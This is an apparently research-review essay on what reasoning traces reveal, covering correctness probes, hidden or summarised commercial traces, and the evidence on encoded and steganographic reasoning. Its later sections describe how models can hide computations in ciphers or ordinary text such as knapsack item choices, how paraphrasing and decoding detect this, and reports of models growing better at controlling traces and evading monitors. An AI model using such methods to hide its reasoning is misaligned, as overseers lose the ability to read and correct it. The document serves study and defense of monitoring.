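A model's activations may indicate that an answer is right even when the model does not write this. Researchers look for such a signal with a probe, a small classifier they train to read a piece of information from the activations. The probe is not part of the model and does not affect what the model writes.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, built probes for the answers that appear partway through a trace. They tested QwQ-32B and five models trained on R1's outputs. They cut each trace at words such as "wait" and "double-check", merged the pieces so that each contained an answer, and had Gemini 2.0 Flash mark the answers right or wrong. From each piece they took the activations h at the last layer and last token. Many of the best probes needed only a weighted sum of these numbers:

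P(answer is right) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the sum into a number between 0 and 1.

A probe can be judged by how often it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, where chance is 50%. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the rate was 84% on MATH, 80% on the AIME and 67% on logic problems. Plain accuracy is less informative here. One probe was 79% accurate on MATH, but about 77% of that model's answers were right, so labeling every answer right would have been nearly as accurate.

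Zhang and colleagues also measured calibration. If a probe is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are right. The average gap between the probe's scores and actual accuracy was 3 percentage points for the Llama model on MATH and 10 on the AIME. The probe trained on MATH still ranked AIME answers fairly well, at 76%, but the gap grew to 28 points, so its scores were not reliable as probabilities on the harder problems.

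The probe may also be detecting easy problems rather than correct answers. Right answers are more common on easy problems, so such a probe would still score well. Zhang and colleagues found that their probes could predict whether an answer would be correct before the model had written it, but a probe that detected only easy problems could seem to do the same. Comparing right and wrong answers to the same problem would rule out this explanation.

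The team then used the probe to decide when to stop the Llama model on MATH. Stopping at the first answer with a score above 0.85 saved 24% of the tokens and gave an accuracy of 88.2%, compared with 88.6% for full traces. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% with no loss of accuracy. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was up to 5 points less accurate for the same number of tokens.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models encode whether an answer is correct but do not use that information efficiently. However, the model may never have learned to stop checking. It was trained to imitate R1's traces, so if R1 kept checking answers in which it already had high confidence, the smaller model would learn to do the same.

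### Answers the trace has not yet stated

A probe can also predict which answer a model will give, whether or not it is right. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did this with much larger models, the 671-billion-parameter R1 and gpt-oss-120b. At successive points in each trace, they compared three predictions of the final answer:

- a probe that combined the activations of all the tokens so far
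- the model's own answer when they forced it to stop
- the judgment of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which saw only the text and could say that it did not yet point to an answer

On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, the probe was accurate almost from the start, well before Gemini could predict the final answer. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all three predictions began near chance and improved gradually.

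The team measured the difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and Gemini's accuracy rose over the trace. A value near zero means that they rose together. For R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b it was 0.435 and 0.227, so its text lagged behind its activations even on the hard questions. Besides being easier, MMLU-Redux asks for facts, while GPQA-Diamond asks for several steps of reasoning. Neither set consists of mathematics problems. Scalena and colleagues, who included mathematics, found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty.

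Two of R1's traces on MMLU-Redux differ in whether the answer changed when R1 checked it. Asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe had predicted its final answer with more than 90% confidence since before the first word. The other question asked for the output of a line of Python 3 code. The probe first predicted the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90%. R1 then wrote in the trace that the versions differ, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched.

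Boppana and colleagues also counted reconsiderations, sudden realizations and backtracks. These made up about 2.0% of steps in the 215 of 522 traces where the probe stayed at least 90% confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the others. According to the paper's abstract, they occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts in belief, but these figures show only that they are about twice as common in traces where the probe was less confident.

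Written reconsiderations and shifts in the probe's prediction did not come in a consistent order. R1's reconsiderations tended to follow a shift on MMLU-Redux but not on GPQA-Diamond, while gpt-oss-120b's tended to come before one. These patterns also changed with the size of the window the team used, so we can't tell from them whether writing "wait" causes a change of mind or reports one.

### Switching off a check

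The strongest evidence that a written check can matter comes from a small model playing Countdown. In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with R1-Zero's method until its traces settled into a fixed format. When asked to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, the model lists one combination after another, marking each failure "(not 28)", until it reaches 40 × 14 / 20 and writes "(this works)". The model therefore always gives its verdict at a known place in the trace, by writing either "this" or "not".

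Lee and colleagues traced this verdict back through the network:

1. They trained a probe at each layer to tell whether the model had just found a solution. Its accuracy was usually above 90% after the first few layers. Adding the probe's direction to the activations could make the model announce a solution it hadn't found, or reject one it had.
2. In the later layers, they found components that favor words such as "success" and others that favor words for failure. Switching off the success components made the model less certain, but it usually still accepted the solution.
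3. They then looked at attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. When the model had found a solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target number in the question. Switching off all 33 disabled the check almost every time.
4. They ranked these heads by how strongly their weights would activate the success components. Switching off just three, all in the same layer, was enough.

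The team tested this on 300 problems that the model had originally solved. Without the three heads, it still wrote the right combination, but it marked it as wrong and went on trying others indefinitely. So the result of the check determined whether the model stopped.

This mechanism compares a result with a number in the question. Most mathematics problems give no such target, so a model would need another way to judge its answer. Even on Countdown, Lee and colleagues found that switching off other sets of heads also disabled the check, so they don't claim to have found the whole circuit. When they repeated the experiment on a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, they had to switch off 351 heads. With those off, the model usually rejected the right combination at first, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it, so it apparently has more than one way to check.

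### From a signal to its use

The Countdown experiment does more than read a signal. A probe can find information that the model never uses, because training the probe only requires that the information be present. To show that the model uses a correctness signal, researchers would have to change the signal without changing the text of the trace. Lowering the signal after a right answer should make the model recheck, and raising it after a wrong answer should make the model stop. A random change of the same size should do neither. In Zhang and colleagues' stopping experiment, an outside program acted on the signal, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model itself uses it.

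Even if an intervention succeeds, adding the direction might only have made the word "not" more likely, without affecting any judgment. If the direction represents a judgment, the effect should persist across different wordings of the verdict.

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a direction in a base Llama model's activations that made the R1-trained version backtrack when they added it to that version's activations. Adding it to the base model had no such effect, so the later training apparently gave an existing representation a new use. The experiment shows that researchers can trigger backtracking by changing a model's activations, but not that the direction normally responds to errors.

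Researchers also look for sparse features, patterns of activation that each appear in only a small share of text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* that a supposed reasoning feature may respond to words that accompany reasoning. They could activate such features with text that contained no reasoning, and suppress them by paraphrasing text that did. In *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026), suppressing the most active features of a 7-billion-parameter model made its traces longer and less informative, even though they contained more self-monitoring language.

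Zhao and colleagues come closer to showing how a model starts to use a check. They could make a model use a check it had not been using, and correct an earlier error, by adding their direction for influential steps to the activations at the verification step.

### What this means for guess-and-check

Lee and colleagues' model fits the guess-and-check view almost perfectly. It tries combinations, and a working check determines when it stops. It is also a small model trained on a game that rewards this approach.

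The guess-and-check view fits the evidence from competition mathematics less well. If R1 mainly proposed complete answers and tested them, it should often have corrected its wrong first answers on the AIME, but it rarely did. Most of the gains from training also came from the reasoning before the first answer. But a model could still guess and check on a smaller scale, by testing a formula or an intermediate claim that never appears as a candidate answer.

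A good internal check would not be evidence against search either, because a solver has to notice that an approach is failing before it can drop it for that reason. *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) reports possible signs of such checking in models that reason without writing text. The models settled on one answer and then switched to another in 32% of cases, and were more accurate when they did. In 72% of these switches, they abandoned the wrong option that most resembled the question. This is only a correlation, but it looks more like correcting a superficial guess than switching at random.

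In Countdown, the model just tries another combination after a failed check. In the Python question, R1's check also turned up a reason for the rejection, the difference between versions, which pointed to the new answer. An experiment could distinguish search from guess-and-check by keeping the rejection in a trace but changing the reason for it. A model that searches should then try something different, while a model that uses only the rejection would continue much as before.

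## What can be learned when the developer hides, summarises or encrypts the trace

Most of the experiments so far need a trace's raw text or the model's weights, so researchers ran them on open models such as R1. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic keep their raw traces private, so outsiders studying how these companies' models reason have to rely on the much more limited information the companies provide.

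### What customers receive

Users of an open-weight model get its full traces, but customers of a closed model mostly see a summary. When o1 came out, Willison noted that a separate mechanism wrote the summaries in ChatGPT. OpenAI's system card for o1, a report on the model's safety tests, describes this mechanism as a second model, the summarizer.

Software developers who used o1 through OpenAI's programming interface saw even less of its reasoning. They paid for the hidden "reasoning tokens" but could see only how many the model had used. OpenAI suggested budgeting for about 25,000 on a suitable prompt.

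By 2026, developers could also receive summaries of a model's reasoning. *Codex, I miss the reasoning summaries*, a thread on OpenAI's forum about GPT-5.6 and other models, mentions signed and encrypted reasoning too. A customer's program stores the encrypted reasoning and sends it back with a later request so the model can use it again. The customer can't read it, and the signature lets OpenAI detect any change to it.

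Each kind of access allows different tests:

| What the researcher has | Mark the argument | Draw a graph of the attempts | Alter a step | Use probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Raw text only | yes | yes | only if the developer reruns the model | no |
| Summary | only as summarized | no | no | no |
| Encrypted block | no | no | no | no |
| Token count | no | no | no | no |

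If the service allows it, a customer can leave out an encrypted block and see whether the model does worse on the next part of a task. This is a crude version of deleting a step. A drop in performance would show that something in the block was useful, but not which sentence.

### Why companies hide traces

OpenAI gave its reasons for hiding o1's traces in the model's announcement, which Willison quotes. The company wanted to monitor the traces, for example for signs that the model was manipulating a user. It said this would work only if the model was free to express its thoughts unaltered, so OpenAI could not train it to make its traces follow company policies or please users. But without that training, the traces may contain things the company doesn't want to show the public. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage.

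Willison took "competitive advantage" to refer to the risk that rivals could train their own models on the traces. That risk is realistic, because Yue and colleagues found that a small model could solve a wider range of problems after training on a stronger model's traces.

### What a summary leaves out

The ten-step trace for the circle problem spent half its steps on the doubling rule, including a second attempt after the rule had already failed. A summary might read:

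> I looked for a pattern in small cases and ruled out doubling. I then counted chords and crossings to get 1 + C(n,2) + C(n,4), and confirmed the formula with six points.

This invented summary is accurate and includes both approaches, but it omits that the model abandoned the chord argument halfway through to try doubling again. The number of repeated states falls from two to zero, so a graph of the summary would make the search look much more systematic than it was.

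A summary can also add reasoning that isn't in the trace. In the trace, the model rejects doubling only because it counts 31 regions instead of 32. If the summarizer wrote that the model "ruled out doubling because it ignores crossings", guess-and-check would look like strategic search.

Summaries also tend to leave out odd wording, probably because they are meant to be readable. Ho and colleagues report that the raw o3-mini traces OpenAI gave Epoch AI contained placeholders, repeated final answers and attempts to fetch information from web addresses the model had made up. These oddities helped the people reading the traces see where the model's knowledge ran out.

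However, summaries still show some changes of course. According to a summary of a crossword attempt that Willison reproduces, o1 found a mismatch between the first letters of two answers and considered "CONS" instead of "LIES". This suggests that the model backtracked for a reason, though a reader can't tell how many other corrections the summary omits.

In OpenAI's published test of its summarizer, the summary contained disallowed content when the answer did not 0.06% of the time. A summary could pass this test and still leave out every failed attempt. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (Asimov's Addendum) points out that outsiders have few ways to check a summary against the true trace. They could run their own summarizer on R1's traces and count the failed branches that remain in the summaries, but the result might not hold for the summarizers that companies use.

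### What the answer alone can show

Some tests need only the final answer. Suppose a researcher repeatedly asks a closed model for the largest number of regions that chords joining 8 points on a circle can make inside it. The correct answer is 99. If most of the wrong answers are 128, the model is probably assuming that each new point doubles the number of regions. Scattered answers such as 98 and 101 would suggest a sound method with arithmetic slips. The correct answers don't show whether the model derived the result or recalled a formula.

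Changing the problem can make a recalled formula give the wrong answer. The researcher could leave out one chord that has three of the remaining points on each side. That chord would have crossed 3 × 3 = 9 others, so leaving it out reduces the number of regions by 10, from 99 to 89. A model that applies the formula unchanged will still answer 99. A model that answers 89 can probably work with the chord argument, although it may have recalled the formula and then adjusted the result.

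The researcher can also ask for a proof. If the proof shows why every four points determine one crossing, it is valid whatever the hidden trace contains. But a model can reproduce a proof from its training data, or find one after guessing the formula, so the proof doesn't reveal how the model reached the answer.

Token counts can help show whether a model used a formula or counted the crossings. There are 15 crossings with 6 points and 495 with 12, so a model that lists them one by one should need roughly 33 times as many tokens for that part of its work. A model that uses the formula should need about the same number each time. Repeated checks can easily confound the comparison because they also lengthen a trace, and token counts can't show whether the model derived the formula or recalled it.

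Evidence that a model recalled an answer sometimes exists outside the model. In 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *Smithsonian* magazine's "Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years" recounts that the solutions were already in the literature, which nobody needed the trace to discover. Thomas Bloom, who maintains the website that had listed the problems as open, called the claim "a dramatic misrepresentation".

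### The unit distance proof

OpenAI's next major claim about an Erdős problem was correct. The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among n points in the plane that can be exactly 1 apart. In 1946 Erdős used a square grid to get slightly more than n pairs, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. In May, OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many n, its construction gives at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014.

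OpenAI describes the model as a general-purpose reasoning model with no added system for searching through proof strategies. If that is true, any search happened in the trace or inside the model, so the trace would be valuable evidence.

OpenAI's announcement calls the chain of thought it released an "abridged version", but Quanta Magazine and Smithsonian magazine call it a "rewritten summary". An abridged trace has gaps but keeps the model's own words, while a rewritten one may also contain wording and reasons that its editors added.

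*Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, a companion paper by Alon, Bloom and seven other mathematicians, discusses the model's reasoning. It quotes a passage about algebraic numbers, the roots of polynomials with whole-number coefficients. According to the passage, the best arrangements can always use such numbers, but the polynomials may have enormous degree. The passage then suggests that this degree might be "a source of possible counterexamples" and that "Number fields deserve a closer look." A number field is a number system made by adding algebraic numbers to the fractions.

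Arul Shankar, one of the nine, noticed that in most of the text the model is looking for a counterexample, even though most experts believed the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically toward the proof from a paragraph that begins "Suppose optimistically that...".

This sounds like strategic search, but the most informative step comes just before the methodical part. Erdős's grid uses one simple number field, and the natural way to generalize it is to choose another field and take more and more points from it. Sawin explains that this gives the same bound as Erdős's grid whichever field one chooses, so the calculation gives no reason to think that changing the field would help. The model's construction instead uses a sequence of fields of growing degree. If the raw trace showed that the model worked out why a single field fails and changed the degree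 for that reason, it would be strong evidence of strategic search. If growing degree was just the next of many ideas, this step would be closer to guess-and-check. An editor tidying the text could easily add or remove the link between the failure of a single field and the change of degree.

Tim Gowers, another of the nine, wrote that he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample "by trying lots of things and at some point getting lucky", but he did not claim that this had happened. He saw no obvious sign in the chain of thought that the model explored ideas less efficiently than people do, though he thought much more "actual thought" might lie behind each step.

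The text also doesn't explain a smaller choice, which was to build the sequence of fields in steps of degree 3 when steps of degree 2 are slightly simpler to write down. Alon and colleagues could not tell why the model did this. They found only a remark that degree 2 might bring "nuisances".

Accounts differ even on what people contributed. The computer scientist Cal Newport, quoted in *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic's latest headlines*, wrote that professional mathematicians had identified the counterexample within a long transcript. According to Alon and colleagues, the model generated the proof in one shot, and people then used Codex to improve the presentation. Their account is more credible because at least one of them had checked the original proof for OpenAI, but others could confirm it if they had the raw output.

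Researchers can study the discovery without the trace by giving other models hints. Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest series of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, he proposes first hinting "look for a counterexample", then suggesting a generalization of the best known construction, and then suggesting a sequence of number fields of increasing degree. The hint that makes a model succeed shows roughly where it was stuck. *OpenAI's math breakthrough played to AI's strengths*, published in Understanding AI, reports that Xiao Ma of the University of Michigan got GPT-5.5 to disprove the conjecture with one small hint. This shows how close an older model was to the result, but not how OpenAI's internal model found it.

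### Samples chosen by the developer

Even a complete raw trace would be only one example that OpenAI chose. The company had tried the model on a collection of Erdős problems but didn't say in its announcement how many. Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine mathematicians, points out that the result doesn't show all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong.

Choosing the best example can make rare behavior look typical. Suppose only 10% of a model's traces contain a methodical search. A developer who looks through 20 of them has an 88% chance of finding at least one to publish.

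Understanding AI raises the possibility that OpenAI ran the unit distance problem many times before the model solved it. A chart from OpenAI shows that the model succeeds in about half its runs at the largest token budget. At that rate, the chance of six failures in a row is less than 2%, so OpenAI would not have needed many attempts unless the first success came on a smaller budget. The choice of problem is a more serious concern, because the released text can't show how the model reasons on problems it fails to solve.

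The raw traces Epoch AI received are better evidence in this respect because they included failures as well as successes. But OpenAI shared only some of its traces, so Ho and colleagues could not rule out selection either. Outside researchers could get a fairer sample by choosing the problems in advance and having the developer hand over every trace.

### Who should see the raw text

Willison, who builds software on OpenAI's models, objected to the company's policy because he could no longer see how a model had evaluated a complex prompt. Mathematicians have a related complaint. In June 2026 a group of them published the Leiden Declaration, which urges researchers to disclose the AI tools they use and to credit earlier work that the AI may have drawn on. Rodrigo Ochigame, who helped write it, said that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the methods, prompts, training data or computing resources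 behind the unit distance result. According to Scientific American, OpenAI did release the prompt for another proof.

There are also arguments against showing traces to everyone. Pan (2026) compares a trace to the debugging output engineers use, and warns that customers who see it end up arguing with the reasoning instead of the answer. The study by Kambhampati's group suggests a worse outcome, because people who saw a trace or a summary accepted more wrong answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues that a written chain of thought is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability.

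These are good reasons not to show raw traces to every user, but weak reasons to withhold them from researchers, who need the text to test whether it is faithful. The competitive risk is a stronger reason, because a rival could train on a large collection of traces no matter who leaked it. Asimov's Addendum proposes graded access as a compromise. Businesses that use AI in critical applications would get full traces, safety researchers would get enough data to check their methods, and regulators of high-risk systems would get records they could audit. A developer could also run tests on its own computers, altering the steps that outside researchers specify and reporting how often the answers changed.

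## Traces the model itself encodes, and reasoning that leaves no text

When a developer encrypts a trace, a readable original still exists. But the model itself may write in a form that people can't follow, or work something out without writing it down. There are four distinct cases, and the evidence for them differs greatly. The invented examples below show how each might look when a model counts the regions for 6 points on the circle.

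| Case | What the model writes |
|---|---|
| Compressed or odd wording | "6 pt: ch 15, X 15, vantage 31 ok" |
| Computation in a cipher | "15 pubeqf, 15 pebffvatf", which is "15 chords, 15 crossings" with every letter moved 13 places |
| Steganographic reasoning | a sensible paragraph about packing a suitcase, in which the choice of items records the two 15s |
| Computation that never reaches the text | "31" |

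Steganographic reasoning is harder to notice than a cipher. A reader knows at once that she can't follow a cipher, but she can read every word of a steganographic trace and has no reason to think the text is about anything else.

### Odd words in published traces

R1-Zero's mixture of English and Chinese was a mild case of drift from ordinary language. In 2025, OpenAI and the testing organization Apollo Research published some stranger traces from o3. Words such as "disclaim", "overshadow", "vantage" and "illusions" appear repeatedly in them where they have no ordinary meaning, often in passages that otherwise make sense.

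*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) examined 14 reasoning models. The models other than Claude sometimes wrote passages that neither people nor other models could follow, then returned to clear prose for the answer. This happened more on harder questions. When a model had to answer from only the legible parts of its traces, its accuracy fell by 53%, which suggests that the illegible parts mattered. But across repeated attempts at the same question, the legibility of a trace did not correlate with whether its answer was right.

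The first result suggests that the model used something in the illegible passages, although deleting them also left gaps that could have confused it. The second result provides no evidence that writing illegibly helped. A model could store a number it needs in a garbled sentence without benefiting from the garbling.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (2025), by the blogger 1a3orn, lists six possible causes of the odd words. The model may be developing a more efficient language, or the words may be useless by-products of training. The model may be using them to refresh its context or to hide something deliberately. They may also result from natural drift, or from a conflict between habits the model has learned. If the words are by-products, deleting only them shouldn't hurt performance. If they belong to a more efficient language, a plain-English version should work as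 well but take more tokens. The test that removed whole passages can't distinguish between these explanations.

### Reasoning in a cipher

*All Code, No Thought* (2025) tested whether models can reason in cipher. The researchers prompted and fine-tuned up to 10 models to reason in each of 28 ciphers and measured their accuracy on mathematics problems. Frontier models reasoned accurately in rot13, the well-known cipher in the table above. Their accuracy could drop sharply in less common ciphers, even when they could correctly translate the same cipher into English.

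Reading a cipher and reasoning in it are evidently different skills, probably because a translator starts from a finished sentence, while a model reasoning in a cipher has to write each new step in it and build on that step, so errors accumulate. Models did better in ciphers that were common in their training data, and more fine-tuning improved their reasoning only slowly.

This suggests that models, at least those of 2025, are unlikely to do general mathematics in a secret language of their own. A code for a narrow task is much easier to learn. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) trained six models to track one small number by writing words with no apparent meaning, and all six learned it within 200 training steps. Each model had only a few possible values to write, whereas a proof in cipher needs a whole vocabulary.

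### Hiding a computation in ordinary text

Schulz and colleagues wanted to know whether models could also hide such a computation. They compared three abilities:

- steganographic messaging, or hiding a value that the prompt supplies inside ordinary text
- encoded reasoning, or computing step by step in text that is openly unreadable
- steganographic reasoning, or computing step by step inside text that appears to answer an unrelated question

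One hidden task was to keep a running total and record only its remainder after division by 2 or 3. A transformer can compute such totals in parallel without writing anything, so a right answer doesn't prove that the model used its text. The other task was a shell game. A ball starts under one of five cups, a series of moves rearranges them, and the model has to output the ball's final position. As far as theorists know, a transformer with a fixed number of layers can't track the ball in parallel through a long series of moves, so at some point it has to write down the ball's position.

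The team switched off the ordinary traces so that a model's limited control over its trace couldn't explain a failure. The models instead had to hide the work in their visible answers, mostly in small formatting variations. Another model, GPT-5-mini, rated how suspicious each answer looked.

When eight frontier models had only instructions and two worked examples, several could hide a message accurately without looking suspicious, but almost none could hide a computation this way. They recorded the first few values correctly and then did no better than chance, which suggests that they worked out those values internally and only then wrote them down. On the shell game, no model did better with steganographic reasoning than when it answered immediately.

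Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. A Qwen model with 35 billion parameters learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and messaging in about a hundred steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it recorded 69% of the values correctly in a five-value task where guessing would give 50%. It was near chance from the third value on, and getting the first two values right and guessing the other three would average 70%.

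Schulz and colleagues then fine-tuned models on finished examples, so that the models wouldn't have to discover the method by trial and error. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to record 95% of the values correctly. For models that never reached 95%, it gives the number of steps they were trained for and the accuracy they reached.

| Model | Running total: messaging | Running total: steganographic reasoning | Shell game: messaging | Shell game: steganographic reasoning |
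|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | over 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,000 | over 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | over 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | over 19,000 (50%) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | over 2,000 (36%) | not tested | not tested |

Guessing would give 33% on the running total and 20% on the shell game. Inkling, the largest model, had only twice as many steps as its messaging run needed, so its failure is weaker evidence than that of Lightning-30B, which had ten times as many.

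Schulz and colleagues suggest the difficulty is that the model has to read back its last hidden value, update it, encode the new one, and write a word that fits the visible topic, all in a single run through its layers. They did not test this hypothesis.

The difficulty disappeared when the visible task was a knapsack problem, in which the solver tries several ways of packing items of different weights and keeps the best. Nobody expects a reason for each attempt, so the model can use its choice of items to encode a hidden value. If the value is 1, then 1, then 0, the model can include the first item in the first two packings and leave it out of the third, and the text still reads like someone trying different packings.

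On this task, GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden value through 24 steps from instructions and examples alone. Its final answers were right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. The other eight models failed. With reinforcement learning, the smaller Qwen model learned a nine-step version in about twenty training steps.

These runs rewarded each hidden value, which ordinary training wouldn't do, so Schulz and colleagues repeated the experiment, rewarding only the final answer. The smaller model stayed at chance. A Qwen model with 397 billion parameters was always right by step 30, and it had started to write the hidden values correctly although it wasn't rewarded for them. So rewarding only the final answer can teach a model to use a hidden trace, as one would expect from R1-Zero's objective. But the prompt had described the code, so this model didn't have to invent one.

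To check whether successful models used their hidden values, the researchers changed one value and let the model continue. Beyond the first three or four positions, no model returned to the correct sequence. Most continued from the false value, and the others lost track completely. The researchers consider this good but not conclusive evidence that the models relied on the hidden text, since a changed value also puts the model in an unfamiliar situation.

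Nobody has yet observed steganographic reasoning in a commercial model. The experiments were meant to find the limit of what models could do, but the frontier models were only prompted, and only the more capable models solved the knapsack problem. A trace on hard mathematics also contains free choices, such as which small cases to try first and what to name a variable.

### Paraphrasing and decoding

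If a trace's wording carries hidden information, rewriting the trace in different words with the same meaning should destroy that information. Roger and Greenblatt (2023) studied this defense in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, and it can also be used as a test. A second model rewrites the trace, the first model continues from the new version, and the researcher compares the first model's accuracy with and without the rewriting. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the model was using something a reader wouldn't see.

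Roger and Greenblatt trained models to benefit from encoded steps. Under favorable conditions, paraphrasing limited even the best codes to about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Recording which of five cups hides a ball takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. At that rate, a model would need nearly 8 kilobytes of prose, well over a thousand words, to encode ten positions of the shell game so that they survive paraphrasing.

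The test can miss a code or falsely suggest one. In the knapsack problem, a code could lie in the choice of items to put in the bag. That choice is part of the meaning, so a faithful paraphrase would preserve the code and accuracy wouldn't fall. Accuracy can also fall because the paraphraser garbled an equation, and it might rise if a capable paraphraser repairs a faulty step. Running the same paraphraser on traces known to hide nothing would show how much accuracy to expect rewriting alone to change.

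A researcher with the model's weights can try to read the hidden content directly. *Unsupervised Decoding of Encoded Reasoning Using Language Model Interpretability* (2025) tested this on a 70-billion-parameter model, trained on R1's outputs, that the researchers had fine-tuned to write its traces in rot13. They used the logit lens. A model normally converts its last layer's activations into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer's activations to show which words would be most probable if the network ended there.

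The words favored in the middle and later layers were often plain English, which the last layers then turned into cipher. The researchers could reconstruct much of the trace without the key by combining these words with automatic paraphrasing.

This worked on a common cipher that replaces each English letter with another, and the model had already learned English. That gives little reason to expect it to work on a code that isn't based on English. Failing to decode a trace would also be weak evidence that it hides nothing, because the model could represent an intermediate result in a form that doesn't correspond to any single word.

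### How well models control their traces

To disguise its reasoning on purpose, a model would have to control what it writes in the trace. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, describes a test of this called CoT-Control. It combines problems from existing benchmarks with instructions about the trace, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding a certain word. CoT controllability is then simple to define:

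controllability = traces that follow the instruction / all traces tested

The 13 reasoning models in the study usually failed to follow instructions about their reasoning traces. OpenAI gives a range of 0.1% to 15.4% for current frontier models. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI probably left that model out of the "current" group because it was about a year old by then. R1 had the lowest score. The models followed instructions about the final answer between 38% and 69% of the time.

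The failures didn't come from misunderstanding the instructions. GPT-5.2, told to avoid the word "XOR", used it, wrote in its trace that it had done so, and then used it four more times. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their scores by up to four percentage points.

Longer traces lowered the scores, partly because each additional sentence gives the model another chance to break the instruction. Suppose a model has a 99% chance of following the instruction in each sentence, independently of the others. It would get through 50 sentences without a mistake about 60% of the time, but through 500 less than 1% of the time. A score therefore means little unless we also know the length of the trace.

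For traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports these scores from OpenAI's tests:

| Model | Traces that followed the instruction | Chance per sentence that would give this score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% | 96.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% | 99.0% |

The last column is a calculation that assumes 50 sentences per trace and independent slips. It shows that a modest improvement in each sentence can raise the score a lot, so the jump to 60.9% doesn't require a new kind of ability, though it is still a large change in practice. OpenAI's system card for Astra confirms that the model controls its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and reports that Astra is less monitorable.

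The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found the same trend in its own tests, published in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). Recent models were better at leaving specified content out of their traces when told to. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), they still had trouble doing this in traces tens of thousands of words long, and the tests don't show how often models do it without instructions. Long traces on research problems are therefore still the hardest for models to control.

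*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than its predecessor at evading monitors in some tests. However, the Russian business site Инк adds that greater control over traces did not always make evasion more successful.

### Why reinforcement learning can lower control or raise it

In the March study, reinforcement learning reduced controllability. The score of one 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, fell to less than a tenth of its starting value as it trained on mathematics. Eight months later, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reported that both reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability.

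The findings are compatible because "reinforcement learning" covers many kinds of training. Training rewarded the OLMo model for correct answers to mathematics problems. This strengthened whatever behavior led to correct answers but did nothing to maintain the model's ability to follow instructions about its trace. If the strengthened behavior included writing longer traces, that would also lower the score.

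Commercial models also train on tasks that reward them for following instructions closely, usually in their answers, and that skill could carry over to their traces. The testing organization METR (2026) found some evidence for such transfer. It fine-tuned models to follow one set of instructions about their traces, then tested them on CoT-Control, where most of the instructions were different. Controllability rose by 5.9% on average, and by 5.0% without the one instruction type that was very similar in both sets.

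Text written by other models could have a separate effect. A model that reads many traces early in training may learn to treat a trace as another style of writing that it can adjust on request. Both explanations are conjectures about OpenAI's models. The OLMo result comes from one small model and one kind of problem, so it was not a good basis for expecting control to keep falling.

### Solving problems without writing anything

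A model doesn't need to disguise its reasoning if it can solve the problem without a trace. Researchers call the difficulty of the problems it can solve this way its no-CoT capability. They measure it by testing which problems of known difficulty the model can solve when it may write only the answer. They often rate difficulty by the time a skilled person would need. A model's no-CoT time horizon is commonly defined as the human solving time at which it succeeds on 50% of problems. If it solves most five-minute problems, half the 40-minute ones and few that take two hours, its horizon is 40 minutes.

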